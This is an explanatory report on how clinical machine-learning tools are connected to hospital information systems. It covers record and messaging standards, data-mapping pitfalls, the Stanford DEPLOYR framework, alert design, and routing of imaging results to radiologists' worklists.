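# Integrating machine-learning tools into legacy hospital information systems: vendors, regulation and the path to routine use

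## The information systems a hospital already runs

A clinical machine-learning tool is software that finds patterns in the data of past patients and applies them to new ones. It may estimate the risk that someone on a ward will develop sepsis, mark a possible tumour on a scan, or draft a note from a recorded consultation. Hospitals already hold the data these tools need, but it is spread across systems that different companies built at different times for other purposes, such as documenting care, reporting laboratory tests and sending bills. Integrating a tool means connecting it to those systems so that it can read live patient data and show its output in the software clinicians already use.

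Electronic systems are now nearly universal in richer countries. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* (Tiwari, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States spent more than $30 billion on incentives under a 2009 law, and that the share of its hospitals with electronic records rose from below 10% to more than 80% in about five years. Connections between the systems have lagged. NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default* reports that 93% of trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals, had an electronic record in 2025, but only 30% had fully integrated two-way data flows.

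### What each system holds

Staff document care, place orders and read results in the electronic health record (EHR). The EHR holds the patient's personal details, diagnoses, medications, progress notes, laboratory results and vital signs. Epic and Oracle Health (formerly Cerner) are two large EHR vendors.

Hospitals also run departmental systems behind the EHR that most clinicians rarely see. The laboratory information system receives test orders, tracks specimens, collects readings from the analysers (the machines that run the tests) and sends out results. Radiology divides similar work between two systems. The radiology information system (RIS) schedules scans and holds the radiologists' worklists and reports, while the picture archiving and communication system (PACS) stores and displays the images. Intensive care and emergency departments often have their own record software.

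These systems need to agree on who the patient is but sometimes do not. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one central system keeps the master copy of each patient's identity and admissions and passes it to the rest. If staff merge two duplicate records and the merge fails to reach the emergency department's software, even a simple query, such as which emergency patients are over 60, will return different results from the two systems.

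Hospitals copy data from all these systems into a data warehouse for analysis. Extraction programs simplify the original databases into a few broad tables, such as patients, drugs and measurements, and usually update them with a delay. Researchers tend to build their models on the warehouse because it is far easier to work with. But a model in daily use needs the same day's data, which is still in the operational systems.

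### How the systems exchange data

The most common link between hospital systems is HL7 version 2 (HL7 v2), a message format from the 1980s. A system sends an HL7 v2 message when, for example, a patient arrives, a doctor orders a test or the laboratory finishes one. Each message is made up of lines of text called segments, which separator characters divide into fields. The first segment lists the sending and receiving applications, the type of event and the version of the format. Another contains the patient's identifiers, name and date of birth. The receiving system returns an acknowledgement to confirm that the message arrived.

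Much of the HL7 v2 format is optional. This helped it spread, but two hospitals can both comply with it and still put the same fact in different fields or code it differently. Some of the researchers whom Tiwari and colleagues reviewed call this a "non-standard standard". Hospitals cope by placing a program called an interface engine between their systems. It checks each message, rewrites it in the form the next system expects, routes it and handles any messages that fail.

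Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire") is newer and works by request. A program requests a specific piece of the record from a server, such as one patient's potassium results since yesterday, and receives a structured reply. The exchange uses ordinary web protocols, whereas HL7 v2 typically runs over direct connections between two systems inside the hospital's firewall, as *Learning HL7 FHIR Using the HAPI FHIR Server* (2018) explains. FHIR is an example of an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another.

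FHIR is mostly used alongside the older format, HL7 v2. The 2021 review *The Fast Health Interoperability Resources (FHIR) Standard* reported that 95% of US healthcare organisations still used HL7 v2, and predicted that any replacement would take years or decades. A new tool may well need HL7 v2 to receive notice of changes and FHIR to look up the details.

Images use a separate standard, DICOM, which covers both the file format and the method of transfer. For a single chest scan, the EHR sends the order to the RIS as an HL7 v2 message, the scanner sends the images to the PACS by DICOM, and the radiologist's report goes back to the EHR as another HL7 v2 message.

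### What makes them "legacy"

Almost all medical facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs still use VistA, a record system that dates back more than 30 years, according to *Veterans Health Care* (2026), testimony from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Technical and performance problems have delayed its replacement by an Oracle Health system, and staff meanwhile must open several applications to book one appointment.

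Decades of local decisions about the software have created a harder problem than its age. VistA has about 130 versions across more than 1,500 sites, according to an audit-office text reproduced by GovForum (2026). Officials told the auditors that they could not fully define the system, because so many places had developed it separately for so long.

A hospital with a modern EHR has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its staff set up the software with their own lists of tests, devices and observations. These local codes change over time and between wards. Albu and colleagues, who drew on a project at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, give the example of a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein. It may appear as "CVC" in some years and under its full name in others, while the kidney ward records dialysis catheters on a special form. A query that omits one of these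 labels misses the patients recorded under it, and the researcher may never notice. Databases also contain patients who do not exist, either test patients that staff use to try out new software versions or "ghost" admissions left over from a move between vendors.

Even a single hospital usually runs systems from several suppliers. The University of Nebraska Medical Center, for instance, uses an EHR from Epic and a laboratory system from CliniSys. Changing how laboratory results reach the record there involves both companies' products and the hospital's own configuration.

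A hospital also cannot shut down all its systems while it reorganises them. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and showed what happens when hospital systems fail. Tully, Rao and colleagues had already been scanning hospitals' internet-facing services to detect ransomware attacks, and in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) they reported disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 were directly relevant to patient care, including staff access to records, image viewers and fetal monitoring. Some hospitals lost their PACS or laboratory system. Most services came back within six hours. The scans measured lost connections at hospitals that use Epic, and could not show how staff coped or whether patients were harmed. Still, an IT department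 has good reason to be slow about connecting anything new to software that the wards depend on around the clock.

### One blood result, from analyser to warehouse

Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot and orders a D-dimer, a test for the fragments that a dissolving clot leaves behind. The EHR sends the order to the laboratory system. A nurse draws the blood, the analyser measures it, and the laboratory system attaches a code to the result and sends it to the EHR. Later, an extraction program copies the result into the warehouse. The number usually reaches the warehouse unchanged, but its meaning is more easily lost.

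Each hospital once used its own codes for tests, and many still do internally. LOINC, a catalogue that the non-profit Regenstrief Institute has maintained since 1994, is meant to give every test a code that other institutions will recognise. For example, the code for potassium in serum or plasma is 2823-3. Each code combines six attributes, including the substance, the type of sample and the method. Whoever assigns a code must know all six, and *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (2026) notes that this information is rarely together in one field.

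Coding mistakes are common. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared the codes in use at five US medical centres with those that the manufacturers recommended for the same tests. Of 331 tests, 136 (41%) had a different code. The results varied widely between centres. Excluding COVID-19 tests, all 29 comparable tests matched at one centre, while 106 of 197 did not match at another. The five centres volunteered for a pilot, so their results cannot give a national rate, but they were large institutions with laboratory-data expertise, and there is little reason to expect smaller hospitals to do better.

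Results can be misread even when the codes are correct. Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, created a simulated patient at the Nebraska centre and at Children's Health in Dallas, and followed nine tests through both hospitals' systems. As test values, they used the averages that laboratories with the same instruments had reported for a shared reference specimen. Both hospitals gave the D-dimer test the same, correct code. Nebraska's result was 278.721 nanograms per millilitre, with an upper limit of 500. The Dallas result was 0.368 *micrograms* per millilitre, with an upper limit of 0.50. In nanograms, the results are about 279 and 368, a real difference that comes from the instruments. A program that matched the codes but ignored the units would treat the Dallas result as about 750 times lower than Nebraska's.

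The discrepancy was worse for troponin, a marker of heart damage, which measured 14 picograms per millilitre in Nebraska and 44.1 in Dallas. The Dallas result is just within the Dallas limit of 45 but more than double Nebraska's limit of 21. The codes also differed, because Dallas had used the one for an older, less sensitive kind of troponin test.

The result's timestamp can change too. Albu and colleagues list five relevant times for one laboratory result: when the clinician orders the test, when the collection is due, when the nurse takes the sample, when a preliminary result appears and when the laboratory validates the final one. If the nurse takes the blood at 08:40 and the validated result appears at 10:30, a researcher may reasonably file the result under 08:40, because the sampling time best describes the patient's condition. But nobody on the ward could have acted on it until nearly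 two hours later. For a positive microbiology culture, the gap is often more than a day. Some extracted timestamps show only when somebody last modified the entry.

FHIR has separate fields for collection time and receipt time, but hospitals have to fill them in properly. *Electronic health record data quality variability across a multistate clinical research network*, a 2023 check of a US research network, found that more than half of the laboratory time data failed at every site where the test produced a figure, mostly because collection times were inconsistent.

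### Why a model has to be connected

Simple scores do not require all this effort, because clinicians can type the relevant values into a web page. About two-thirds of US physicians use MDCalc, a collection of clinical calculators, according to *Establishing a multidisciplinary initiative for interoperable electronic health record innovations* (2021). Connecting the calculator to the EHR still helped. In an initial evaluation, a version that filled in a stroke-risk score from the EHR found, in more than half of patients, possible risk factors that clinicians had not noted.

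Machine-learning models generally use many more inputs than a calculator does. A model that used 50 inputs for each of 400 inpatients and recalculated every hour would need 20,000 values an hour. Those values are already in the hospital's systems, and software can fetch them when a new result arrives or at a set time.

Clinicians' habits also favour integration, although they are a weaker argument for it than the number of inputs. Doctors liked a web-based cancer survival calculator described in *Development, Feasibility, and Small-Scale Implementation of a Web-Based Prognostic Tool* (2017) but hardly used it in the clinic; its developers suspected that the time needed to enter data was one reason. A radiologist interviewed for *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025) would drop any AI tool that took too many clicks. Both studies are small,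 and in the review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025), only 11% of the included studies reported workflow obstacles as a barrier for physicians.

For a long time, few models worked with hospital records in practice. *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System* (Kamel Rahimi, Pienaar et al., 2024) searched the literature up to April 2022 for those that did. It screened 1,247 papers and kept 26, of which 17 described an actual implementation. Use has since become common, by hospitals' own account. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu et al., 2025) analysed surveys from 2023 and 2024, in which about 75% of US general hospitals reported machine learning or other predictive models in their EHR.

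What a tool must connect to depends on what kind of tool it is:

- **Risk predictors** use record data such as laboratory results, vital signs and diagnoses to estimate the chance of a future event. The functions that US hospitals reported most often in those surveys were of this kind: predicting risks for inpatients and picking out outpatients who need follow-up.
- **Image-analysis tools** take scans in DICOM form and return marks, measurements or a priority for the radiologist's worklist. They depend mainly on the PACS and RIS.
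- **Language-model tools** read or draft text. Some summarise existing notes, while others turn a recorded consultation into a new one. In a 2025 trial at Oxford University Hospitals, BMJ Group's *A paper-free NHS remains a distant reality, suggests BMJ analysis* reports, nearly 87% of users of such a voice tool spent less time on documentation.

### Two measures of accuracy

Researchers who test a risk predictor or an image-analysis tool usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not. For example, a model might give scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who later deteriorate, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who stay well. There are six ways to pair a patient who deteriorates with one who stays well, and the model ranks every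 pair correctly except the one scored 0.4 and 0.6. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

A nurse who has to answer the alerts will care more about the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the score at which the hospital sets the alert and on how common the condition is. For example, an alert might catch 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flag 10% of the others. In a hospital where 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, it produces 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, a positive predictive value of 30%. In a hospital where only 10 of 1,000 will deteriorate, it produces 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a value of 7%. The model's AUROC can be the same in both hospitals, but a nurse in the second would answer about 13 alerts for each patient who will deteriorate.

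## Getting data out of the health record and a prediction back into it

A model trained on a hospital's data warehouse can score old records. To score a patient currently on the ward, the hospital also needs software that starts the model at the right moment, fetches the patient's current data and puts the result where somebody will read it. Hospitals that have built such software have mostly not published the details, but *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework for running researchers' own models inside the Epic record at Stanford Health Care in California.

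### How DEPLOYR works

Stanford's researchers train their models on the hospital's data warehouse, which holds de-identified records of more than 2.4 million patients. For predictions about current patients, the models use data from the database where Epic stores entries as staff make them. Data is extracted and rearranged several times between this database and the warehouse, so the same potassium result may have a different name and format in each. The team therefore writes a mapping that matches each of the model's inputs, or "features", in the warehouse to the same item in the live record.

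A trigger must then start the model. An event trigger fires when a clinician does something in the record, such as signing an order or discharging a patient. A timer trigger fires at set intervals, perhaps every 15 minutes, and suits a model for sepsis or deterioration, since patients can get worse while nobody has their record open. A timer, unlike an event, isn't tied to one patient, so the software must first request a list of patients from the EHR, such as everyone in a unit.

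For each patient, the software requests current data through both standard FHIR interfaces and Epic-specific ones. Stanford obtained the credentials for both by registering its software in Epic's app marketplace. The software converts the replies into the same form as the training data. The model then calculates a probability, a step known as inference. The software writes this probability back to the record, either as a value staff can look up or as an alert that interrupts them.

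DEPLOYR also saves every prediction in a separate database, with the patient's identifier, the time and the inputs. A small program later retrieves the outcome from the health record. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days of discharge, for example, the program checks whether the patient was readmitted in that time. A dashboard compares predictions with outcomes for all patients and for groups defined by characteristics such as sex and race.

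### One laboratory order, from signature to score

In early 2023, the Stanford team used the framework to run 12 models that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal. Such models could help clinicians avoid tests whose results are easy to predict. The example below uses the magnesium model, which is the simplest to follow because each order produces a single result. The inputs are those that Corbin and colleagues used, but the patient is invented.

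1. A clinician signs an order for a magnesium test. The click sets off an alert rule in Epic, which shows nothing on the screen but sends a web request containing the patient's identifier.
2. The request reaches a small program in Stanford Health Care's own cloud account, which holds the magnesium model.
3. The program uses the identifier to request the patient's age, sex and race, the diagnoses on the problem list, medication orders from the past 28 days and laboratory results from the past 14 days.
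4. The program turns the replies into counts. The team had divided the training values for each laboratory test into five bands, from lowest to highest. This patient has had three recent magnesium results, two in the second band and one in the third, so the program enters a 2 and a 1 in the matching positions. The magnesium model's full list has 14,917 positions, most of which are zero for any one patient.
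5. The model, a random forest, combines the answers of many decision trees and returns a probability of 0.08 that the new result will be outside the normal range.
6. The program saves the probability. If the hospital had chosen to show it, the program would also send a reply to Epic, which would display it as an alert while the clinician was still placing the order.
7. Once the laboratory has reported the magnesium level, another program fetches it and stores it beside the prediction.

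Clinicians saw none of these predictions, because this was a silent trial. It ran for five weeks and cost less than $300 in cloud computing. The models were generally a few points less accurate than they had been on warehouse data.

### What can fail at each step

Some failures produce an error message, which staff can investigate. Others produce a plausible but wrong score, and these are harder to notice.

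A trigger can pick the wrong patients if the researchers chose their training group with hindsight. For example, if they excluded everyone who went home within a day, a model triggered at admission will still score those patients, because nobody yet knows who they are. A trigger can also reach the wrong member of staff. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, reused DEPLOYR to predict the results of a genetic test for blood cancers. They wanted to ask each physician for their own prediction at the moment of ordering, but a nurse or another colleague usually placed the order, so they had to email the physicians instead.

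Data may also be missing when the model runs. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether a patient with chronic inflammation of the colon will need surgery within six months. The model needed to know which drugs were prescribed at the current visit, but the hospital's systems did not supply this in time, so clinicians had to enter it in a form. Vital signs have the same timestamp problem as laboratory results, because a model cannot use a reading until staff have entered it. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests training on the time of entry rather than the time of measurement.

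Mapping errors are especially likely to go unnoticed. Poddar and colleagues found about ten variables for blood pressure, which differed by type of measurement and patient position, and two systems that each recorded the patient's location. A correct mapping can also stop working later. During the study by Kim and colleagues, an EHR update changed the names of some medications. A model that counts drugs by name misses any name it does not recognise, so it treats a patient who takes the drug like one who does not. Kim and colleagues' model still had an AUROC of 0.77 on live orders, against 0.76 on past ones. But the study was planned for only 100 live orders, and the uncertainty range, 0.66 to 0.87, does not rule out a real drop in performance.

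Developers can build some protection into the inference step. COMPOSER, the sepsis model in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, gives no score when a patient's data look too unlike the training data, which may indicate an unfamiliar case or a typing error. Speed also matters at this step, because a correct prediction is of little use if it arrives after the clinician has signed the order. More complex models take longer to run.

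Even pairing predictions with outcomes can mislead. If an alert persuades a clinician to cancel a magnesium test, there will be no result to compare with the prediction. The cancelled tests will tend to be those with the most predictable results, so the model will look worse than it is. DEPLOYR can show or withhold the output at random, which allows the team to correct for the missing results.

A silent trial can reveal many of these faults before a patient is affected. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, for a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. The hospital ran the model on its own computers at each of 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, and stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. However, a silent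 trial cannot show how clinicians will react to a score, or how their reactions will alter the data.

### SMART on FHIR and CDS Hooks

Stanford's alerts depend on a web service specific to Epic. Any EHR vendor can adopt HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a standard for the same kind of exchange. (HL7 is also the organisation that publishes HL7 v2 and FHIR, and CDS stands for clinical decision support.) A hook is a point in a clinician's work, such as opening a patient's chart or selecting an order, at which the EHR calls an outside program. The hook described in HL7's *Order Sign* fires just before a clinician signs an order, when details such as the dose are complete but the clinician can still change them. The EHR sends the outside program the draft orders and the identifiers of the user and the patient.

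The outside program should reply in about half a second, which leaves little time to collect data. CDS Hooks offers two ways to speed this up. The program can list in advance the data it needs, such as the patient's latest result for a diabetes test, and the EHR can attach those items to its call. The EHR can also send a short-lived access token, which the program uses to fetch the data itself. The token works only for that program and only for data that the current user may see. The EHR may use either method, both or neither.

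The standard also guards against one of the silent failures above. If the EHR looks for a diabetes result and the patient has none, it must send an explicit empty value. If it did not or could not look, it must leave the item out. The program can then distinguish a patient who never had the test from a failed lookup. If the program cannot obtain data it needs, it must return an error rather than a guess.

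Advice comes back as a "card" with a summary of less than 140 characters and one of three levels of urgency. A card can also offer a change to the order, which the clinician can accept with a click, or a list of reasons for rejecting the advice. The EHR controls how the card is displayed and can report back whether the clinician accepted or overrode the advice. A hospital could use those reports to see whether clinicians act on a model's output.

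A card can also open a larger application through SMART on FHIR, a standard for starting apps from within the EHR. When a clinician opens such an app, the hospital's authorisation server gives it an access token and the identity of the patient on screen. The app can then read that patient's data through FHIR without the clinician having to search for the patient again. SMART on FHIR suits tools that need more than a line or two of text, such as one that helps a doctor and patient decide about lung-cancer screening. CDS Hooks is better for brief advice that should appear even if the clinician doesn't look for it.

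CDS Hooks responds to what a user is doing, so it cannot start a model that checks every inpatient at three in the morning. That model needs a timer and some other way to write its results into the record. FHIR has a standard format for predicted risks, called RiskAssessment, which *FHIR-Former* uses to store its scores. But an EHR that lets programs read data through FHIR may not let them write it. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system tested with OpenEMR, an open-source EHR. The version tested did not accept any clinical data through FHIR, so the developers had to add each alert as a note through OpenEMR's own interface, and that part of their software will not work with other EHRs.

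### Score columns, messages and alerts

At Stanford, a score can appear as a column in the list of inpatients, in the chart beside the vital signs, or in a message to a clinician's inbox. None of these interrupts anyone's work. In the list, a clinician can point at the score to see its recent trend and the inputs that contributed most. According to Corbin and colleagues, only the column requires an interface from Epic's own machine-learning platform. A hospital that runs its own models may therefore still need one of Epic's AI products to show the results in the most convenient place.

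People can overlook a passive display. An interruptive alert is harder to miss, but it takes time from every clinician who receives it, even when it is wrong. It can also delay clinicians before it appears. HL7's *Da Vinci* guide, which covers insurance coverage checks, warns that an EHR may block a clinician from signing an order until every connected service has replied.

At the setting its developers chose, COMPOSER catches 80% of sepsis cases, but earlier work put its positive predictive value at 20.1%, or about four false alarms for every correct one. A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which an alert appears, but it will then miss more patients. Yan and colleagues illustrate the choice with a hypothetical model that predicts death and recommends a palliative-care consultation. One setting produces about 7 alerts a month, half of them correct, but misses many patients,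 while another produces about 49 and misses fewer. The first is more practical if every alert goes straight to a small specialist team, but 49 may be manageable if the patients' own doctors review the alerts first.

For predictions that do not need an immediate response, the same team prefers to email one person who can coordinate the care. In one project, it tells pharmacists which inpatients are at high risk of vomiting. Email is too slow when a patient is deteriorating, and Poddar and colleagues describe a model that pages the nurses and doctors responsible. Interruptive alerts make most sense when somebody has to act within minutes, or when the clinician is making the relevant decision, as with the magnesium order.

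Clinicians may see a score and still ignore it. Kim and colleagues showed haematologists the model's estimates in cases where the model had disagreed with the ordering physician. The haematologists changed their own estimates in only 20% of these cases, and never by enough to switch between expecting a positive result and expecting a negative one.

### Four places to run a model

DEPLOYR is a service that the hospital runs itself. Hospitals can also run a model on the EHR vendor's platform, as a scheduled job on the data warehouse, or on a stream of HL7 v2 messages.

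| Design | Delay | Hospital's control | Staff needed | Dependence on the EHR vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's platform | Short, if the platform uses live data | Limited to what the platform supports | Fewest | High: the vendor supplies the data, the computing and the display |
| Hospital-run service that calls interfaces | Seconds after an event, or the length of the timer | High | Most: data scientists, cloud engineers, EHR and security specialists | Moderate: the service needs the vendor's interfaces and alert tools |
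| Batch job on the warehouse | Often up to a day | High | Data scientists and the warehouse team | Low for reading data, higher for write-back |
| HL7 v2 message stream | Minutes or less | High | Interface and cloud engineers, as well as data scientists | Low for reading new events, higher for history and write-back |

The vendor's platform can be quick to use. In 2021, a researcher at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, told Healthcare IT News' *An Epic cognitive computing platform primer* that deploying a COVID-19 model on Epic's platform took about seven weeks. Using the vendor's platform also makes it easier for hospitals with the same EHR to share models. But Corbin and colleagues found such platforms difficult to use for models that researchers had trained on their own data warehouse, and Kim and colleagues object to their cost and inflexibility. Both teams had built an alternative,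 so they are not neutral, though other research hospitals are likely to have the same practical difficulty with warehouse models.

Running its own service gives a hospital the most freedom but requires the widest range of skills. Stanford Health Care formed a data-science team within its IT department to support DEPLOYR, and the team's work includes repairing the connections to the EHR whenever an upgrade breaks them. The team's salaries cost far more than the cloud bill, which is under $300.

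Batch jobs are simpler, because models can run on tables like those they were trained on. Their delay is a serious problem for an emergency alert but matters little for many other purposes. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* describes a registry that takes in warehouse data once a day. A model then works out whether a patient probably had sepsis in each six-hour period, so that the hospital can monitor its quality of care. The language-model tool in *EHR-MCP* (2025) also reads a warehouse that copies the record daily.

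Message streams can deliver new data quickly. The University of Wisconsin Hospital sends clinical notes as HL7 messages to a cloud service that screens them for signs of opioid misuse. The review *Bridging the Gap* reports that, in silent testing, an alert was ready within minutes of a clinician entering a note. Cybersecurity approval caused the longest delay in building the system. Poddar and colleagues likewise report that failing to get security clearance significantly delayed a go-live, and they recommend addressing clearance from the start.

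COMPOSER's developers combined a message stream with FHIR because such a stream mainly reports new events. Their cloud platform uses admission, transfer and discharge messages to track who is in the hospital and where, and it requests those patients' data through FHIR every hour.

### SickKids, Mayo and other hospitals

The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto started its PREDICT programme in 2023. It took a different approach from Stanford's, building a central repository of 18 tables that cover patients, visits, medications, laboratory results and other data. The repository serves many models as well as the hospital's ordinary reports. The same tables can supply data for both training and daily predictions, which should avoid much of the mapping between a research warehouse and a live record. But the hospital spent considerable time and money on the repository, and its data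 can be a day old. When Yan and colleagues described it in January 2025, the hospital was working to add live HL7 messages and FHIR connections.

One of the SickKids projects needs only a daily update because it makes its predictions every morning before the doctors' rounds. Another needs a prediction at a fixed time before each operation, and operating schedules change, so the team combined the two kinds of trigger. Live scheduling data sets a timer, which then starts the model. Each model also goes through a silent trial before clinicians see its output. Yan and colleagues did not report whether the programme improved care, so their account supports the design only as a workable way to deliver predictions.

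*A Clinician's Guide to Running Custom Machine-Learning Models* (Ryu, Ayanian and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota brought a model into its live EHR to predict which emergency patients would need admission. Doctors who were also data scientists led the work. They had built and validated the model themselves, but needed experts from across the institution to solve the engineering problems. Ryu and colleagues came from departments including hospital medicine, emergency medicine, laboratory medicine and IT, which suggests the range of expertise involved.

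*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes how a London hospital used the same kind of prediction to forecast total admissions over the next few hours. The forecasts combined each emergency patient's chance of admission, calculated from live records, and allowed for patients who had yet to arrive. They were wrong by an average of 4.0 admissions. A bed manager can use this total without any write-back to individual patients' charts, which removes one of the harder steps.

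Hospitals are still building their own systems. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, October 2026) describes a real-time model that predicts critical deterioration in the paediatric intensive care unit at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Like Stanford, SickKids and Mayo, the hospital is a large research institution with specialists in both medicine and data science. Smaller hospitals may struggle to assemble such a team. Poddar and colleagues advise anyone attempting a first deployment to build for a single model and only later turn the result into a general platform.

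## Connecting an imaging model to the scan archive and the radiologist's worklist

Imaging models read mainly from the PACS and need much less data mapping than models that use patient records. A chest X-ray, for example, arrives as one or two files in a standard format, and the image is most of the model's input. The hard parts are choosing which scans go to which model and returning a result that the image viewer, the RIS and the written report can all use.

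Royal Surrey County Hospital in England has used a commercial chest X-ray tool from Harrison.ai since September 2024. Phillips writes in *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey* that the department takes about 40,000 chest X-rays a year and that four specially trained radiographers report roughly 95% of them. The tool assesses each new X-ray within 90 seconds, outlines possible abnormalities and places an alert in the PACS if the X-ray looks urgent. This account comes from staff who use the tool or helped to install it, one of whom used to work for Harrison.ai.

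### From the X-ray machine to the model and back

Suppose a GP refers a patient with a persistent cough. The radiographer selects the patient from a list on the X-ray machine, which copies the patient's identifier and the order number into the image file's header. Every DICOM file has a header, a set of labelled fields that also give the type of machine, the body part and the direction of the beam. An examination, or "study", contains one or more series of images. The machine sends the study to the PACS over the hospital network, which works only if staff have already set up the two systems to recognise each other.

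A rule then determines whether the study goes to the model. A rule for a chest tool might accept only digital chest X-rays, taken from the front or the back, of patients aged 16 or over. The rule can run in the PACS, in the RIS, on the X-ray machine or in a router, a program that reads the headers of incoming images and forwards them. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a version for CT scans in which the PACS forwards each study once the technologist has completed it, and a cloud server then selects the algorithms, if any, for each series.

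The model can run on a server in the hospital or in the cloud. If a cloud model cannot reach the PACS directly, a program that can reach it has to hold temporary copies of the images. A hospital may also want to remove patients' names before images leave the building. Software must then restore the right identity to each result, and a mistake could attach the result to another patient. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative that sets out how products should use standards such as DICOM and HL7 together, lets hospitals decide whether to remove identities, but its *AI Workflow for Imaging (AIW-I)* (2020) warns that removing and restoring them adds work and risk.

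The tool sends its result to the PACS as another DICOM object. It copies the patient and study identifiers from the original X-ray, so the PACS files the two together and the viewer can show them side by side.

### Four forms of result

A tool can return its findings in several forms, often more than one at once. The forms differ mainly in how much other software can do with them.

| Form | In the viewer | In the RIS worklist | In the written report |
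|---|---|---|---|
| Picture added to the study | An extra image that the user cannot adjust | Nothing to sort by | The radiologist dictates any values |
| Structured DICOM report | Findings and measurements, with their locations | Another program can turn a coded finding into a priority | Values can fill in automatically |
| Segmentation | An outline or coloured area over the original scan | Nothing to sort by | Useful only through measurements made from it |
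| Priority flag | Nothing, unless the PACS also displays alerts | The study moves up | Nothing |

The picture, which DICOM calls a secondary capture, might be a copy of the X-ray with a box drawn around a suspicious area. It is the easiest output to install because nearly any viewer can show it. But if the tool measures a lung nodule at 7 millimetres, the number is stored only as pixels. Barnett, in *Imaging Informatics*, complains that radiologists have to dictate these measurements themselves, which is slow and can cause mistakes.

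A structured report stores the same measurement in coded fields, which a reporting program can copy into the radiologist's draft. In Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, a breast-density tool sends its grades from ten mammography sites into dictated reports this way. The grades pass through a gateway, a program that matches each coded value to the right place in the report and can convert units if two suppliers use different ones. Barnett's company sells such gateways, so his enthusiasm for them should be treated with some caution. But the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals also chose coded results for a system they built themselves. According to *Automated Integration of AI Results into Radiology Reports Using Common Data Elements*, the team registered its liver and spleen measurements in a shared radiology catalogue, which gave each one a unique identifier.

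Coded results can also record that a model checked for a condition and did not find it. Otherwise, a radiologist who sees no result cannot tell a clear X-ray from one that the model never analysed. IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) therefore gives negative findings their own code, "clinical finding not suspected", followed by the condition's name. It did not adopt an older DICOM pattern that lists the condition as a finding and then marks it "absent" in a subordinate field. A program that overlooked that field would read a negative result as positive.

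A segmentation marks which pixels belong to a structure, such as a haemorrhage or the liver. Other software can use it to calculate the structure's volume or to compare the structure with its appearance on a later scan.

### Changing the order of the worklist

A priority flag usually starts as one of the coded findings. Suppose the model detects a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. A program reads this result and sends the RIS an HL7 message with the finding and a code for how abnormal it is. A large pneumothorax might be coded as critical and a small one as abnormal. In IHE's design, the message leaves out outlines and locations, which do not help the RIS sort studies.

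The RIS ranks studies using the flag together with the information it already uses, such as the urgency of the order, the reason for the scan, the requesting department and how long the study has waited. Each hospital sets its own policy for this ranking. A hospital could also rank studies by the model's confidence, but IHE notes that some models produce a statistically sound estimate, others only a rough one and others none, so a score of 0.9 from one tool may not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

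Flags help most when the queue is long and the tool flags few studies. If 200 X-rays are waiting in a department that reads 100 a day, an urgent one at the back would wait two days. If the tool flags it and nine others, staff will reach it within the first tenth of a day's work, but if the tool flags 100, it could still wait a full day. Phillips reports that the Royal Surrey's tool has trouble separating more severe cases from less severe ones, which limits how finely it can sort them. Prioritisation can also lengthen the wait for patients whose abnormalities the tool misses, because flagged studies go ahead of theirs. An earlier reading does not guarantee an earlier diagnosis, since the patient may still have to wait for a CT scan.

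At Vestre Viken, a hospital trust in Norway, the model's result affects whether patients go home as well as the order in which X-rays are read. Philips (2026), which supplies the trust's platform, reports that radiographers send outpatients' injury X-rays to a fracture tool and get an answer within a minute. The RIS uses that answer to flag and prioritise cases, and patients with negative findings generally go home. If the tool misses a fracture, an injured patient could be sent home, which is a more serious error than a longer wait for a report.

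### Wrong labels and missing scans

The selection rule relies on header fields that people and machines fill in, sometimes wrongly. If a radiographer takes a chest X-ray with the machine still on its shoulder setting, the header may give the body part as "shoulder". The rule then finds no match, so the X-ray never reaches the model, and no error message appears. The study keeps its ordinary place in the queue, and a radiologist who is used to seeing alerts may take the absence of one as reassurance.

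A wrong label can also send the model an image it cannot interpret. An abdominal X-ray labeled "chest" passes the routing rule, and the model may return a confident finding about lungs that are barely in the picture. A check for unfamiliar inputs, like the one in the COMPOSER sepsis model, could catch some of these images.

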